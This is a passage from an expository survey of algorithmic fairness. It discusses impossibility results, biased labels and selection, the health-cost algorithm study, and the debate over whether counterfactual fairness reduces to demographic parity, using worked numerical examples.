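The program had access to everyone's true outcome when it made the lists, so these results show only that a suitable list exists, not that a model could find it from the features. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) provides better evidence that a usable method exists. Its method adjusts a trained model's output to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. In the paper's experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance.

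How accurate predictions must be to satisfy the measures approximately depends on the size of the tolerance compared with the gap in base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a bound for calibrated scores. If average scores for people with the same outcome differ between groups by at most five points, the average distance between score and outcome is at most 0.05 divided by the gap in base rates. For the lending groups, whose base rates are 30 points apart, the limit is 0.17. That requires very accurate predictions, since giving everyone a score of one half produces a distance of 0.5. For the 12-point gap in Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the limit is about 0.42, which a mediocre score can meet. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, while Bell and colleagues found plenty of solutions. These findings are compatible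 because "nearly" is a loose requirement when the tolerance is five points.

A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. Suppose the lending bank becomes very selective and approves only 20% of good borrowers in each group, with a predictive value of 80%. The false positive rates are then 5% and 1.25%, less than four points apart, so the bank passes. But one rate is still four times the other, a ratio set by the base rates. ProPublica's complaint was about a ratio of this kind. Approximate compatibility addresses concerns about the difference in points between two rates, but does much less to address concerns about relative risk.

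Developers also cannot always rely on better predictions for every group. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that learning from a finite sample can leave groups with unequal errors even when the data contain no noise.

### A spectrum between demographic and predictive parity

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that demographic parity and predictive parity are two ends of one scale. Using their division of gaps into direct, indirect and spurious parts, a court or regulator decides whether business necessity justifies each part. A justified part must be the same size in the predictions as in the real outcomes, and an unjustified part must be zero in the predictions. The result is demographic parity if no part is justified and predictive parity if every part is.

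Suppose repayment rates differ by 30 percentage points between two groups, with 20 points due to employment, 5 to a direct effect of group membership and 5 to where people live. If a regulator accepts only employment as a justification, predicted repayment rates should differ by 20 points. Earlier path-specific methods removed the forbidden effects but set no target for the permitted ones, so a lender could have exaggerated the effect of employment and still met their requirements.

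In their COMPAS analysis, a hypothetical court lets predictions reflect racial differences in age and sex, but not a direct effect of race or its effect through criminal record or the seriousness of the charge. The table shows how much each part adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points.

| | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictions |
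|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect, through record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Under this court's rule, Northpointe's predictions fail on the first two parts. The adjusted predictions pass, because what remains of those parts is small enough to be chance. They are also closer to demographic parity, but less well calibrated. Plečko and Bareinboim then varied what the court allowed. When it allowed more, the predictions were closer to predictive parity and more accurate, but the gap between groups was wider. Allowing for age and sex made little difference.

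The 6-point direct effect is striking because race had almost no direct effect on reoffending. But "direct" here means any influence that does not pass through the few variables in the data. COMPAS also uses answers to a long questionnaire, which may account for some of the 6 points. The analysis therefore gives a reason to examine the questionnaire but does not prove disparate treatment.

The scale turns the choice between two formulas into a series of narrower questions about what a lender or court may take into account, which people can debate one at a time. It does not remove the mathematical conflict, so a classifier still cannot satisfy the measures at both ends.

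### When behaviour changes the base rates

Equalised odds and predictive parity do not conflict when groups have equal base rates, so another possible solution is to equalise those rates, though editing the data is not enough. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had the same base rate. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

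The alternative is to change what people do. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax, knowing that an imperfect classifier will judge them. Complying has a cost, which varies from person to person. It also raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR. A person therefore complies if

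cost ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

where the stakes are how much better off a favourable decision leaves them. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom this holds, so an institution can raise the rate by raising the stakes.

Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity together. It first randomises some decisions to equalise the error rates, as Hardt and colleagues do, and then sets each group's stakes so that the same share of each group complies. Suppose the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in group a and 1 in group b, and that TPR − FPR is 0.5. Without any incentive, 50% of group a and 16% of group b would comply. With stakes of 2 for group a and 4 for group b, 84% of each group complies. The base rates are then equal, so the two measures no longer conflict, but the same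 favourable decision is worth twice as much to a member of group b as to a member of group a.

If one group faces higher costs throughout, as in this example, unequal stakes are unavoidable. In other cases, the same stakes can produce equal compliance rates in both groups. If group a's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead, stakes of 4 for everyone lead 84% of each group to comply. But if group b's average cost also changes from 1 to −1, the only equal stakes that equalize compliance are negative, meaning the institution has to punish compliance. Only 16% of each group then complies, which is plainly worse than leaving the conflict in place.

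The model shows that base rates can change, whereas the impossibility theorems assume they are fixed. It applies to behaviour that people can still change, such as paying taxes or following regulations, but not to a criminal record or a medical diagnosis. An institution would also need to know how costs are distributed in each group. A bank that offered one racial group better terms for the same approval would be treating applicants differently because of race. The solution therefore meets two statistical conditions only by making the same decision worth more to one group than to another.

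## What the measures do when the data are biased

The base rates that bring fairness measures into conflict come from records, which can be biased. Label bias means the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong for one group, for example because a lender logs that group's late payments more strictly. Selection bias means the records cover an unrepresentative part of the population, such as only the people police chose to search.

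### A perfect copy of biased records

Loftus and colleagues object that a classifier can satisfy equalised odds or calibration and still preserve an existing bias. Both measures compare predictions with the recorded outcome Y, so a classifier that reproduces Y exactly satisfies both, even if Y reflects that bias.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on 100 past borrowers from each group, and 50 in each group repaid. The records are correct for group a. In group b, the records list 30 of the 50 repayers as defaulters because their branch reports any payment a day late as a default. The recorded base rates are 50% and 20%, the same as in the earlier lending example. The features include the branch, which lets the classifier reproduce the records without error.

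| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Really repaid | 50 | 50 |
| Repaid according to the records | 50 | 20 |
| Positive predictions | 50 | 20 |
| True positive rate, using the records | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, using what really happened | 100% | 40% |

Measured against the records, the false positive rate is also zero in both groups, and every positive prediction is correct. Equalised odds and predictive parity hold exactly, and an auditor who has only these records will find nothing wrong with the error rates. But the bank will refuse people like the 30 reliable borrowers at the strict branch.

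Loftus and colleagues make the same objection to accurate records of defaults when employers' prejudice caused the defaults. A bank can accept the objection to false records, since correcting them costs it nothing, but resist this one, because it loses money on a real default whoever caused it.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), divide fairness measures into two kinds. A measure is bias-preserving if a classifier that predicts the labels with zero error always satisfies it, and bias-transforming otherwise. They found that 13 of 20 measures from a 2018 review were bias-preserving.

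Their opening example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to assign A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. It fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results. This reproduced past patterns, as intended, but it gave strong pupils at weak schools lower grades than they deserved. Pupils from ethnic minorities were more likely to lose out.

The table applies the test to the main measures.

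| Measure | Type | Result for a perfect copy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds, equal opportunity | Preserving | Passes, because it makes no errors in either group |
| Calibration, predictive parity | Preserving | Passes, because every prediction matches the label |
| Demographic parity | Transforming | Fails if recorded base rates differ |
| Conditional statistical parity | Transforming | Fails if they differ among people with the same accepted factor |
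| Individual fairness | Transforming | Fails if similar people have different labels |
| Counterfactual and path-specific fairness | Transforming | Fails if A affects the label by a forbidden route |
| Unawareness | Depends on the data | Passes if the other features predict the labels exactly |

This division does not match the one between causal and non-causal measures. Counterfactual equalised odds, for instance, is causal but would count as bias-preserving. A college satisfies it by admitting exactly the applicants who would be recorded as earning a degree if admitted, even if biased examiners decide who earns one.

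The name "bias-preserving" is slightly misleading, because a classifier can satisfy these measures by copying biased labels but does not have to. For example, a bank that approves everyone also satisfies equalised odds. A bias-transforming measure does not guarantee that the right bias disappears. Wachter and colleagues value such measures mainly because they require someone to decide openly which disparities are acceptable, for example by choosing the accepted factor in conditional parity.

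Wachter and colleagues also argue that the choice of measure matters in EU law, which in their view aims at substantive equality (a level playing field in practice) as well as formal equality (the same rules for everyone). An accurate model that meets only a bias-preserving measure will often repeat past disparities. They therefore think that someone alleging indirect discrimination need only show, as a first step, that significant disparities existed in the field where the model is used. The organisation must then prove that its practice serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful means would achieve it. This defence could fail because a bias-transforming measure may be a less harmful means.

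The argument is most persuasive where the labels are earlier human decisions, such as whom a manager hired. It is weaker for a bank with accurate repayment records. Wachter and colleagues accept that lending only to people who can repay is a legitimate aim that also protects borrowers, and a bias-transforming measure may not achieve that aim equally well. They also think bias-preserving measures can be appropriate in testing and in decisions where existing disparities are acceptable.

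### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

An accurate label can still be the wrong one to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes that offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later costs and health, data that outside researchers rarely get.

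The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. It was meant to identify health needs, but its makers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
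|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were well calibrated for cost but not for health. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients still received less care because of poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treated them. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

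To measure the effect on enrolment, a simulation replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th-percentile threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Demographic parity would have made matters worse. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but received 17.7% of the automatic places, so they already qualified at a higher rate than white patients. Equalising the rates would have taken places away from Black patients, who needed more of them.

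Changing the label raised the share of Black patients selected much more than doctors' reviews of the original scores did. The researchers trained new models without race as an input, varying only the outcome to predict. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-scoring 3% were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year, the figure was 26.7%. With doctors reviewing the original scores, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

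The new label may still be biased, since people who rarely see a doctor can have undiagnosed illnesses. But blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by checking calibration, a bias-preserving measure, against a better outcome, so in this case the choice of outcome mattered more than the choice of measure.

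### Who gets into the data

Better labels do not help if the data are biased in whom they include. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who search people in the street for drugs and discriminate by race in choosing whom to stop. Suppose the police search 200 people from each of two racial groups and find drugs on 20 people in group a and 50 in group b. At least two causal structures fit these figures.

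In the first case, race affects drug possession (race → drugs), perhaps through poverty. The police search people at random, so race has no influence on who gets searched and the figures are representative: 10% of group a and 25% of group b carry drugs.

In the second case, race is unrelated to drug possession, and 10% of each group carry drugs. Each group has 1,000 members, 200 of whom go to certain bars. Of the bar-goers, 30% carry drugs, compared with 5% of everyone else. The police search 200 people in group a at random and find drugs on 20. In group b they search 160 bar-goers and 40 others, and find drugs on 50 people (48 bar-goers and 2 others). They do not record who goes to the bars. The graph is race → selected ← H → drugs, where "selected" means the police searched the person and H is the hidden factor, going to the bars.

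| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 200 | 200 |
| Found with drugs | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) |
| Whole group carrying drugs, first structure | 10% | 25% |
| Whole group carrying drugs, second structure | 10% | 10% |

Race and bar-going (H) are unrelated in the population, but both affect who gets searched, so they become related in the records, where 80% of group b are bar-goers, compared with 20% of group a. This makes race look like a predictor of possession.

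No statistical measure can distinguish the two structures, because the joint distribution of race, outcomes and predictions among the people searched is the same in both. A given classifier trained on these records will therefore get the same result on each measure whichever structure is true, and more records of the same kind would not change this.

Searching a random sample of everyone would settle the question, because it amounts to the intervention do(selected = true). The gap would then disappear in the second structure. Reliable knowledge of how the police choose whom to search could also settle it. If both structures are partly true, the usual statistical adjustments cannot separate the real difference from the one that selection created.

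The police may use the figures to justify searching group b more often, which will produce more arrests in that group and seem to confirm the decision. Selection can also shift a gap in the opposite direction. If the police had searched group a mainly at the bars and group b at random, the figures for the same population would have been reversed.

Ferrara describes a similar problem in rankings built from comparisons between pairs of candidates. If members of a minority rarely appear in comparisons, some methods treat the missing comparisons as a lack of merit.

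### Training on biased labels

Experiments suggest that wrong labels do more harm than underrepresentation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on seven data sets, with subjects ranging from income to skin conditions. The experiments removed some members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, or did both, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people harmed fairness less than researchers usually assume, but wrong labels combined with strong proxies could do far more damage. However, the experiments treat the original labels as correct, and some of these, such as the reoffending records in the COMPAS data, may already be biased.

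*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) explains why proxies matter when labels are biased. Suppose reviewers score job applications and take ten points off everyone in group b. If a model can infer the group from the text of an application, it learns to take off the same ten points. If its inputs contain no information about the group and the groups are the same size, it takes five points off everyone, and the ranking does not change. The paper therefore replaces opaque numerical summaries of the text with features based on a readable rubric. Hiding the protected attribute can help against label bias, but only if the remaining inputs don't reveal it.

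A fairness constraint can also correct biased labels, even if it is one that Wachter and colleagues call bias-preserving. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves this for equal opportunity. In a variant of the bank example, the 30 wrong labels are scattered at random among the 50 repayers in group b. The features perfectly distinguish repayers from defaulters but don't indicate which labels are wrong.

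A classifier that minimises errors on these records, and knows each person's group, will refuse everyone in group b, because refusing them produces only 20 apparent errors, while approving the 50 who look reliable would produce 30. Equal opportunity rules this out unless the bank also refuses the good borrowers in group a, which would bring the total to 70 apparent errors. The best option that satisfies the constraint is to approve the 50 repayers in each group, which gives 30 apparent errors but no real ones. The constraint makes the classifier more accurate, so even a bank that cares only about accuracy has a reason to adopt it.

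Equalised odds does not work here. The 30 mislabelled repayers count as false positives, so group b has an apparent false positive rate of 30/80, or 37.5%. To match that rate at the lowest apparent cost, the bank would have to approve about 19 of the 50 real defaulters in group a.

Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity also fails when labels are wrong. That seems mistaken for this kind of mislabelling, because it leaves the number of reliable applicants in each group unchanged. Approving the 50 reliable applicants in each group is correct and satisfies demographic parity. Their objection holds when people are missing from the data. If half of the 50 repayers in group b are missing from the records, the correct classifier approves 25 of the remaining 75 people, or a third, compared with half of group a. This classifier violates demographic parity but satisfies equal opportunity and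 equalised odds.

The theorem allows for imperfect prediction but depends on strong assumptions. The best classifier must give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups and have the same error rate in each, with its errors spread evenly. The wrong labels must fall at random among the disadvantaged group's positive cases, and the proof assumes unlimited data. Under these assumptions, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and that classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time. This holds no matter how many of the group's positive cases are mislabeled, as long as some are labeled correctly.

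The most important assumption is that the mislabelling is random. In the first version of the example, repayers with the wrong label could be identified by their branch. A classifier that reproduced the records therefore satisfied equal opportunity with no apparent errors, and the constraint would have changed nothing. The constraint can help correct the same 30 wrong labels when they are spread at random. Since a strict branch or a prejudiced manager usually affects some people more than others, many real data sets probably lie somewhere between these two cases.

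*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions. For equal opportunity to recover the best classifier on the true data, that classifier must itself satisfy the constraint and be robust, and the bias must stay within certain limits. A bank with only biased records still has no direct way to check these conditions.

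Another remedy is to give more weight to the disadvantaged group's positive cases until its recorded base rate matches the other group's. This works when the only problem is either missing positives or wrong labels, but it can fail when problems combine. Suppose that group b has 30 repayers and 90 defaulters, the same 25% base rate as group a. If 60 of the defaulters are missing from the records and 15 of the repayers are wrongly labelled as defaulters, the records contain 15 repayers among 60 people, which is again 25%. Because the base rates match, the method changes nothing, even though half of the repayers are mislabelled.

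Auditors face the same difficulty if the test labels are also wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) addresses this for systems that outline objects in images, where correct labels may be expensive or impossible to obtain. It proposes measures that detect the direction of the labelling errors for each group, so an auditor can examine the data as well as the model.

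### Corrections that go too far or not far enough

Demographic parity overcorrects when part of a recorded gap is real. Suppose the records show 30 fewer people repaying in group b than in group a, and that 15 of those 30 really repaid and 15 really defaulted. The true repayment rates are then 50% in group a and 35% in group b. A bank that copies the records approves 20 people in group b and refuses 15 good borrowers. A bank that approves 50 people in each group lends to at least 15 people in group b who will default. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that parity in lending could lead to more bankruptcies in the group it is meant to help. Choosing between copying the records and imposing parity therefore requires an estimate of how much of the gap is real.

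A causal model can be used to make that estimate, but it removes only the bias it describes. Suppose the bank's model includes prejudice in hiring but has no arrow from group membership to the choice of branch. A counterfactually fair classifier may then use the branch as an input, since the model treats it as unaffected by the protected attribute. The classifier will learn to refuse customers of the strict branch, most of whom belong to group b, and still be counterfactually fair according to the model. Because the model's assumptions are explicit, a critic who knew about the branch could point out the missing arrow.

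In a 2020 article (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Kusner and Loftus warn that many causal models can fit the same data and that a bad one can make discrimination worse. They advise researchers to draw on experiments and expert knowledge, and to check how much their conclusions change when they relax the assumptions. The bank could start by comparing how its branches record late payments.

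## Whether counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity

An auditor can check demographic parity by counting decisions, but checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that nobody can fully test. If the two measures were equivalent, building that model would be wasted effort. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that they are equivalent, at least across a whole population. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither measure implies the other in general.

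### The claim of equivalence

Half of the argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A counterfactually fair predictor uses background variables, such as a student's knowledge. Rosenblatt and Witter point out that these must be unrelated to the protected attribute, because otherwise the model would make people's merit depend on their race or sex. If knowledge has the same distribution in both groups, any prediction calculated from knowledge alone does too, which satisfies demographic parity.

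The other half starts from a predictor that satisfies parity, such as one a college uses to convert each test score into a rank within the applicant's group. Rosenblatt and Witter treat this rank as the applicant's background variable and define a new predictor that outputs it. An intervention on the group does not change background variables, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. It also gives everyone the same prediction as the original predictor.

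They acknowledge that *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* had already shown that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their own result applies to a developer who can choose the model. This is a large concession, since such a developer can always choose one that makes the existing predictor look fair.

They also compared six methods on the law-school data. Three were their versions of the Level 1, 2 and 3 methods of Kusner and colleagues. Two were simple benchmarks that adjusted ordinary predictions, one by standardising them within each group and the other by matching ranks across groups. The last was a linear model with no fairness constraint. They tested whether predictions tended to be higher in some of the four combinations of race and sex than in others, with a small p-value being evidence of such a difference.

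| Method | Prediction error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Standardising within groups | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| No constraint | 0.881 | below 0.001 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two benchmarks beat all three causal methods on fairness, accuracy and speed, and report that loan-default and synthetic health data support their findings. The law-school figures justify this conclusion for Level 2, which had slightly higher error than the benchmarks and no better parity. Level 3 was more accurate than either benchmark but failed the parity test.

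Silva objects that their Level 1 is really fairness through unawareness because, unlike the original, it uses grades and test scores, which race and sex affect. Level 3 assumes that the residuals are unrelated to race and sex, but in the data they were related. Silva argues that such a failure is evidence against the fitted causal model, not the definition of fairness.

The methods also ranked individuals differently. In a sample of 40 Black men, the benchmarks kept the order given by the unconstrained model, while the causal methods changed it a great deal. Rosenblatt and Witter think that keeping the order makes an algorithm more trustworthy. Silva replies that we should expect methods using different information to disagree when grades are this hard to predict. In Silva's test, an ordinary regression ranked students in an order that poorly matched their actual grades, so it is unclear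 why anyone should preserve that order. The disagreement also weakens the claim of equivalence, because Level 2 and the benchmarks all passed the parity test but would favour different people.

### When counterfactual fairness implies parity

Silva accepts the first half of the argument for causal models in which the predictor uses only background variables unrelated to the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues had described this connection in an appendix in 2017. They added that parity need not follow if the features do not determine the background variables exactly. For example, if a test is less reliable in one group, estimates of ability for that group will cluster more closely around the average, and fewer of its members will pass a high threshold.

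Parity can also fail because a predictor uses something that is related to the protected attribute but not caused by it. In the earlier Chinese university example, 60% of the men and 40% of the women come from cities. Suppose the university admits every applicant from a city and nobody else. Changing an applicant's sex would not change where she comes from, so the rule is counterfactually fair, but it admits 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The university could treat location as a protected attribute too, but Silva stresses that the definition does not require this. Path-specific measures are even less connected to parity, because they permit some effects of the protected attribute.

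Demographic parity is a useful test of counterfactual fairness where counterfactual fairness implies it. Bhadane and colleagues prove that this implication holds in the standard model of the Berkeley admissions, which has no hidden common causes. Under that model, the gap between admission rates of 44% and 35% is enough to reject counterfactual fairness, though equal rates would not have established it.

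### Why parity does not imply counterfactual fairness

The second half of the argument fails because calling a rank a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. To tell whether a prediction is counterfactually fair, the college needs to know what an applicant would have scored as a member of the other group. It cannot infer this from her rank in her own group without further assumptions.

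Silva demonstrates the problem with an example in which test scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 in group 0 and 70 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. In this example, nothing affects both group membership and scores. Each person has two potential scores, one for each group, but the college sees only one of them.

The college standardises each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by 10. It admits everyone whose result is at least 1, which puts the cutoff at 70 in group 0 and 80 in group 1. About 16% of each group qualifies, so demographic parity holds.

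An applicant from group 0 scores 75, which is a standardised score of 1.5, and the college admits her. Whether it would have admitted her as a member of group 1 depends on the correlation, ρ, between the scores people would have in each group. Given her actual score, the score she would have had in group 1 is normally distributed with an average of 70 + 15ρ and a standard deviation of 10√(1 − ρ²).

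| Correlation between the two scores | Her average score in group 1 | Her chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 39% |
| 0 | 70 | 16% |

In the actual world her admission is certain, so the rule is counterfactually fair to her only if the correlation is 1. The college's records fit every row of the table equally well, because they give the distribution of scores in each group but never both scores for one person. Even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random, it would not reveal the correlation.

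A Level 3 model, in which group membership adds the same number of points to everyone's score, sets the correlation to 1 by assumption. In that model, standardising the scores does achieve counterfactual fairness. Silva argues that this result depends on the causal assumption and that parity alone does not guarantee it.

Demographic parity is not enough even if the correlation is 1. Zhang and colleagues describe a university that admits men and women at the same rate, but the only women it admits are those who faced few barriers. Equal opportunity has the same weakness, since the university can select among qualified women in the same way.

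A correlation below 1 can be more or less serious, depending on its source. If better schools help some pupils much more than others, changing a person's group would change her standing, which is real counterfactual unfairness. But luck on test day also lowers the correlation, and an applicant who retook the test in her own group would probably not score exactly 75 either. Generali Lince and colleagues therefore redraw the luck at random in both worlds and compare people of the same ability. In their version, luck alone does not make the standardised scores unfair.

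The original claim therefore holds only in one direction, from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity, and only in models where everything the predictor uses is unrelated to the protected attribute. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats it as established that the two are equivalent, and concludes that counterfactual fairness shares the shortcomings of parity.

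### Causal settings that match each group measure

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask which group measure, if any, matches counterfactual fairness in a given causal setting. In their analysis, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only the part of the features that the protected attribute does not affect. The answer depends on how that part came to be related to the protected attribute and the outcome in the data.

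| Setting | Example | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes the authorities record, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Illness and social class both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the features | Finances and group membership both affect who becomes a bank's customer | Calibration |

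With measurement error, the usable part of the features is unrelated to race, so fair predictions are also unrelated to race. In the laboratory data, illness and class become related because both affect who gets tested, and test results are related to class only through illness. Fair predictions are therefore unrelated to class among people with the same illness, so they satisfy equalised odds.

At the bank, customers' finances become related to their group, but customers with the same finances are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. If a fair score captures all the relevant financial information, customers with the same score therefore have the same chance of repayment in each group. Customers with the same yes-or-no prediction may have different chances of repayment in each group, because the prediction combines customers with different finances.

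Anthis and Veitch tested this on a standard income data set, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. In each setting, the counterfactually fair predictor had a gap of at most 0.004 on the matching measure and gaps of 0.08 to 0.82 on the other two. With measurement error, it was less accurate than an ordinary predictor on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Because the researchers created the biases themselves, the test confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real data fit one of the three settings.

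The theory assumes that the protected attribute does not affect the outcome itself, which excludes the case in which employers' prejudice causes borrowers to default. The theory also assumes "faithfulness", meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. That is reasonable for effects that arise naturally, but a developer who enforces parity may produce an exact cancellation on purpose. Silva's college, for example, cancels the effect of group membership on the score by subtracting each group's average. Anthis and Veitch suggest using methods for group fairness to achieve counterfactual fairness, but faithfulness is least safe to assume when those methods are used.

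### Edited photographs of faces

Researchers can rarely observe counterfactuals, but image editing can approximate them. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a generative model to change the apparent sex of people in 720 photographs from the CelebA collection and 632 from the LFW collection. Five people then judged each pair of original and edited images, using guidelines that covered features such as facial hair, jawline and make-up. Only pairs that at least three of them accepted stayed in the data, 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW.

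Five other people checked the remaining pairs. They judged that the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Hair colour and smiling, which the edit was not supposed to change, stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8% of checks.

The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Counterfactual disparity is the percentage of image pairs, each an original and its edited version, for which the prediction changes. The equalised-odds gap is the largest percentage-point difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label get a given prediction. "Counterfactual pairing" trains a classifier to represent the original and edited images similarly.

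| CelebA | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 |
| Jung and colleagues' remedy | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 |

Counterfactual pairing removed about three quarters of the counterfactual disparity, but the gap between the sexes grew. On LFW, counterfactual disparity also fell, from 18.06 to 9.20, while the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74.

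Jung and colleagues attribute this to traits such as hair length, which are correlated with sex but, in their causal model, not caused by it. The edit changes a person's beard or jawline but not their hair length, so a classifier that relies on hair length will treat both versions of a photograph alike but treat men and women differently on average. Jung and colleagues prove that the equalised-odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier can't exceed a limit set by its sensitivity to such traits.

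They tested the explanation by editing hair length separately. This changed 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.4% of those made by the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing. The latter had learned to ignore the features that the first edit changed, and apparently relied more on hair instead.

The remedy uses the ordinary classifier as a teacher, because it depends less on hair length. For each pair, it averages the teacher's internal representations of the two images and trains a new classifier to reproduce that average for both. With the new classifier, editing hair length changed only 10.9% of predictions. On LFW, the remedy reduced disparity to 7.94 and the gap to 1.88. The improvement on CelebA is large, but a gap of 13 points is still far from equalised odds, and accuracy fell by about 2.5 points.

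The results also show that group fairness does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. One method designed to reduce group differences cut the LFW gap from 7.66 to 2.15 but reduced disparity only from 18.06 to 16.07.

The study compares counterfactual fairness with equalised odds, so it provides only indirect evidence about demographic parity. The counterfactual dataset is also small, so a disparity of 2.53% on CelebA amounts to about six pairs. A more serious problem is that the researchers use "sex" to mean visible physical characteristics, and a beard does not cause short hair. If the protected attribute were sex as a social category, it would influence how people wear their hair, and a proper counterfactual would change the hair too. A classifier that relied on hair length would then fail counterfactual fairness as well.

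### Telling the measures apart in a particular case

An analyst can start by checking whether the inputs to a counterfactually fair predictor have the same distribution in each group. Law-school tests by Generali Lince and colleagues show how much this matters. Their correction for counterfactual fairness also removed almost all of the parity gap between Black and white students when they estimated ability with the 2017 Level 2 model, but left 77% of it when they used a neural network. Enforcing parity directly removed more than 99% of the gap but made measured counterfactual unfairness almost 17 times as large.

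A predictor that used only the neural network's estimates of ability still left 69% of the parity gap, so those estimates must have differed between the races. The dispute is whether that difference reflects something race does not cause or an effect of race that the model failed to remove. Records of which schools the students attended and what those schools offered, or other evidence about where the difference comes from, could settle this, but better parity figures can't.

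For a rule like the college's standardised scores, the question is whether group membership affects everyone in the same way. If an experiment with names on applications finds that a name hurts some kinds of applicant far more than others, a model with one fixed penalty is wrong. Finding no such variation would not prove the model right, since the effect could still differ between people who look alike in the records. Silva recommends more work on methods that give a range of possible answers when the data can't determine one. For the applicant with 75 points, the college could report that her chance of admission had she been in the other group would be 63% if the correlation is 0.8 and 39% if it is 0.5, and explain which correlations it considers plausible.

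## Whether causal claims about race and sex can be justified and tested

Those percentages depend on the assumption that it makes sense to ask how an applicant would have fared in another group. A critic could object that race and sex might not be the kind of thing that has effects, so the question has no definite meaning, or that it might have an answer that nobody can find out.

### No causation without manipulation

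In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland published the motto "no causation without manipulation", which he and Donald Rubin had made up. Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation* that an analyst studying a cause must name an intervention that someone could carry out at least hypothetically, even if ethics or physics rules it out in practice. Aspirin meets this condition because a doctor can give or withhold it, but race doesn't obviously meet it. In a later formulation quoted in *Causes*, Holland described causes as "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess".

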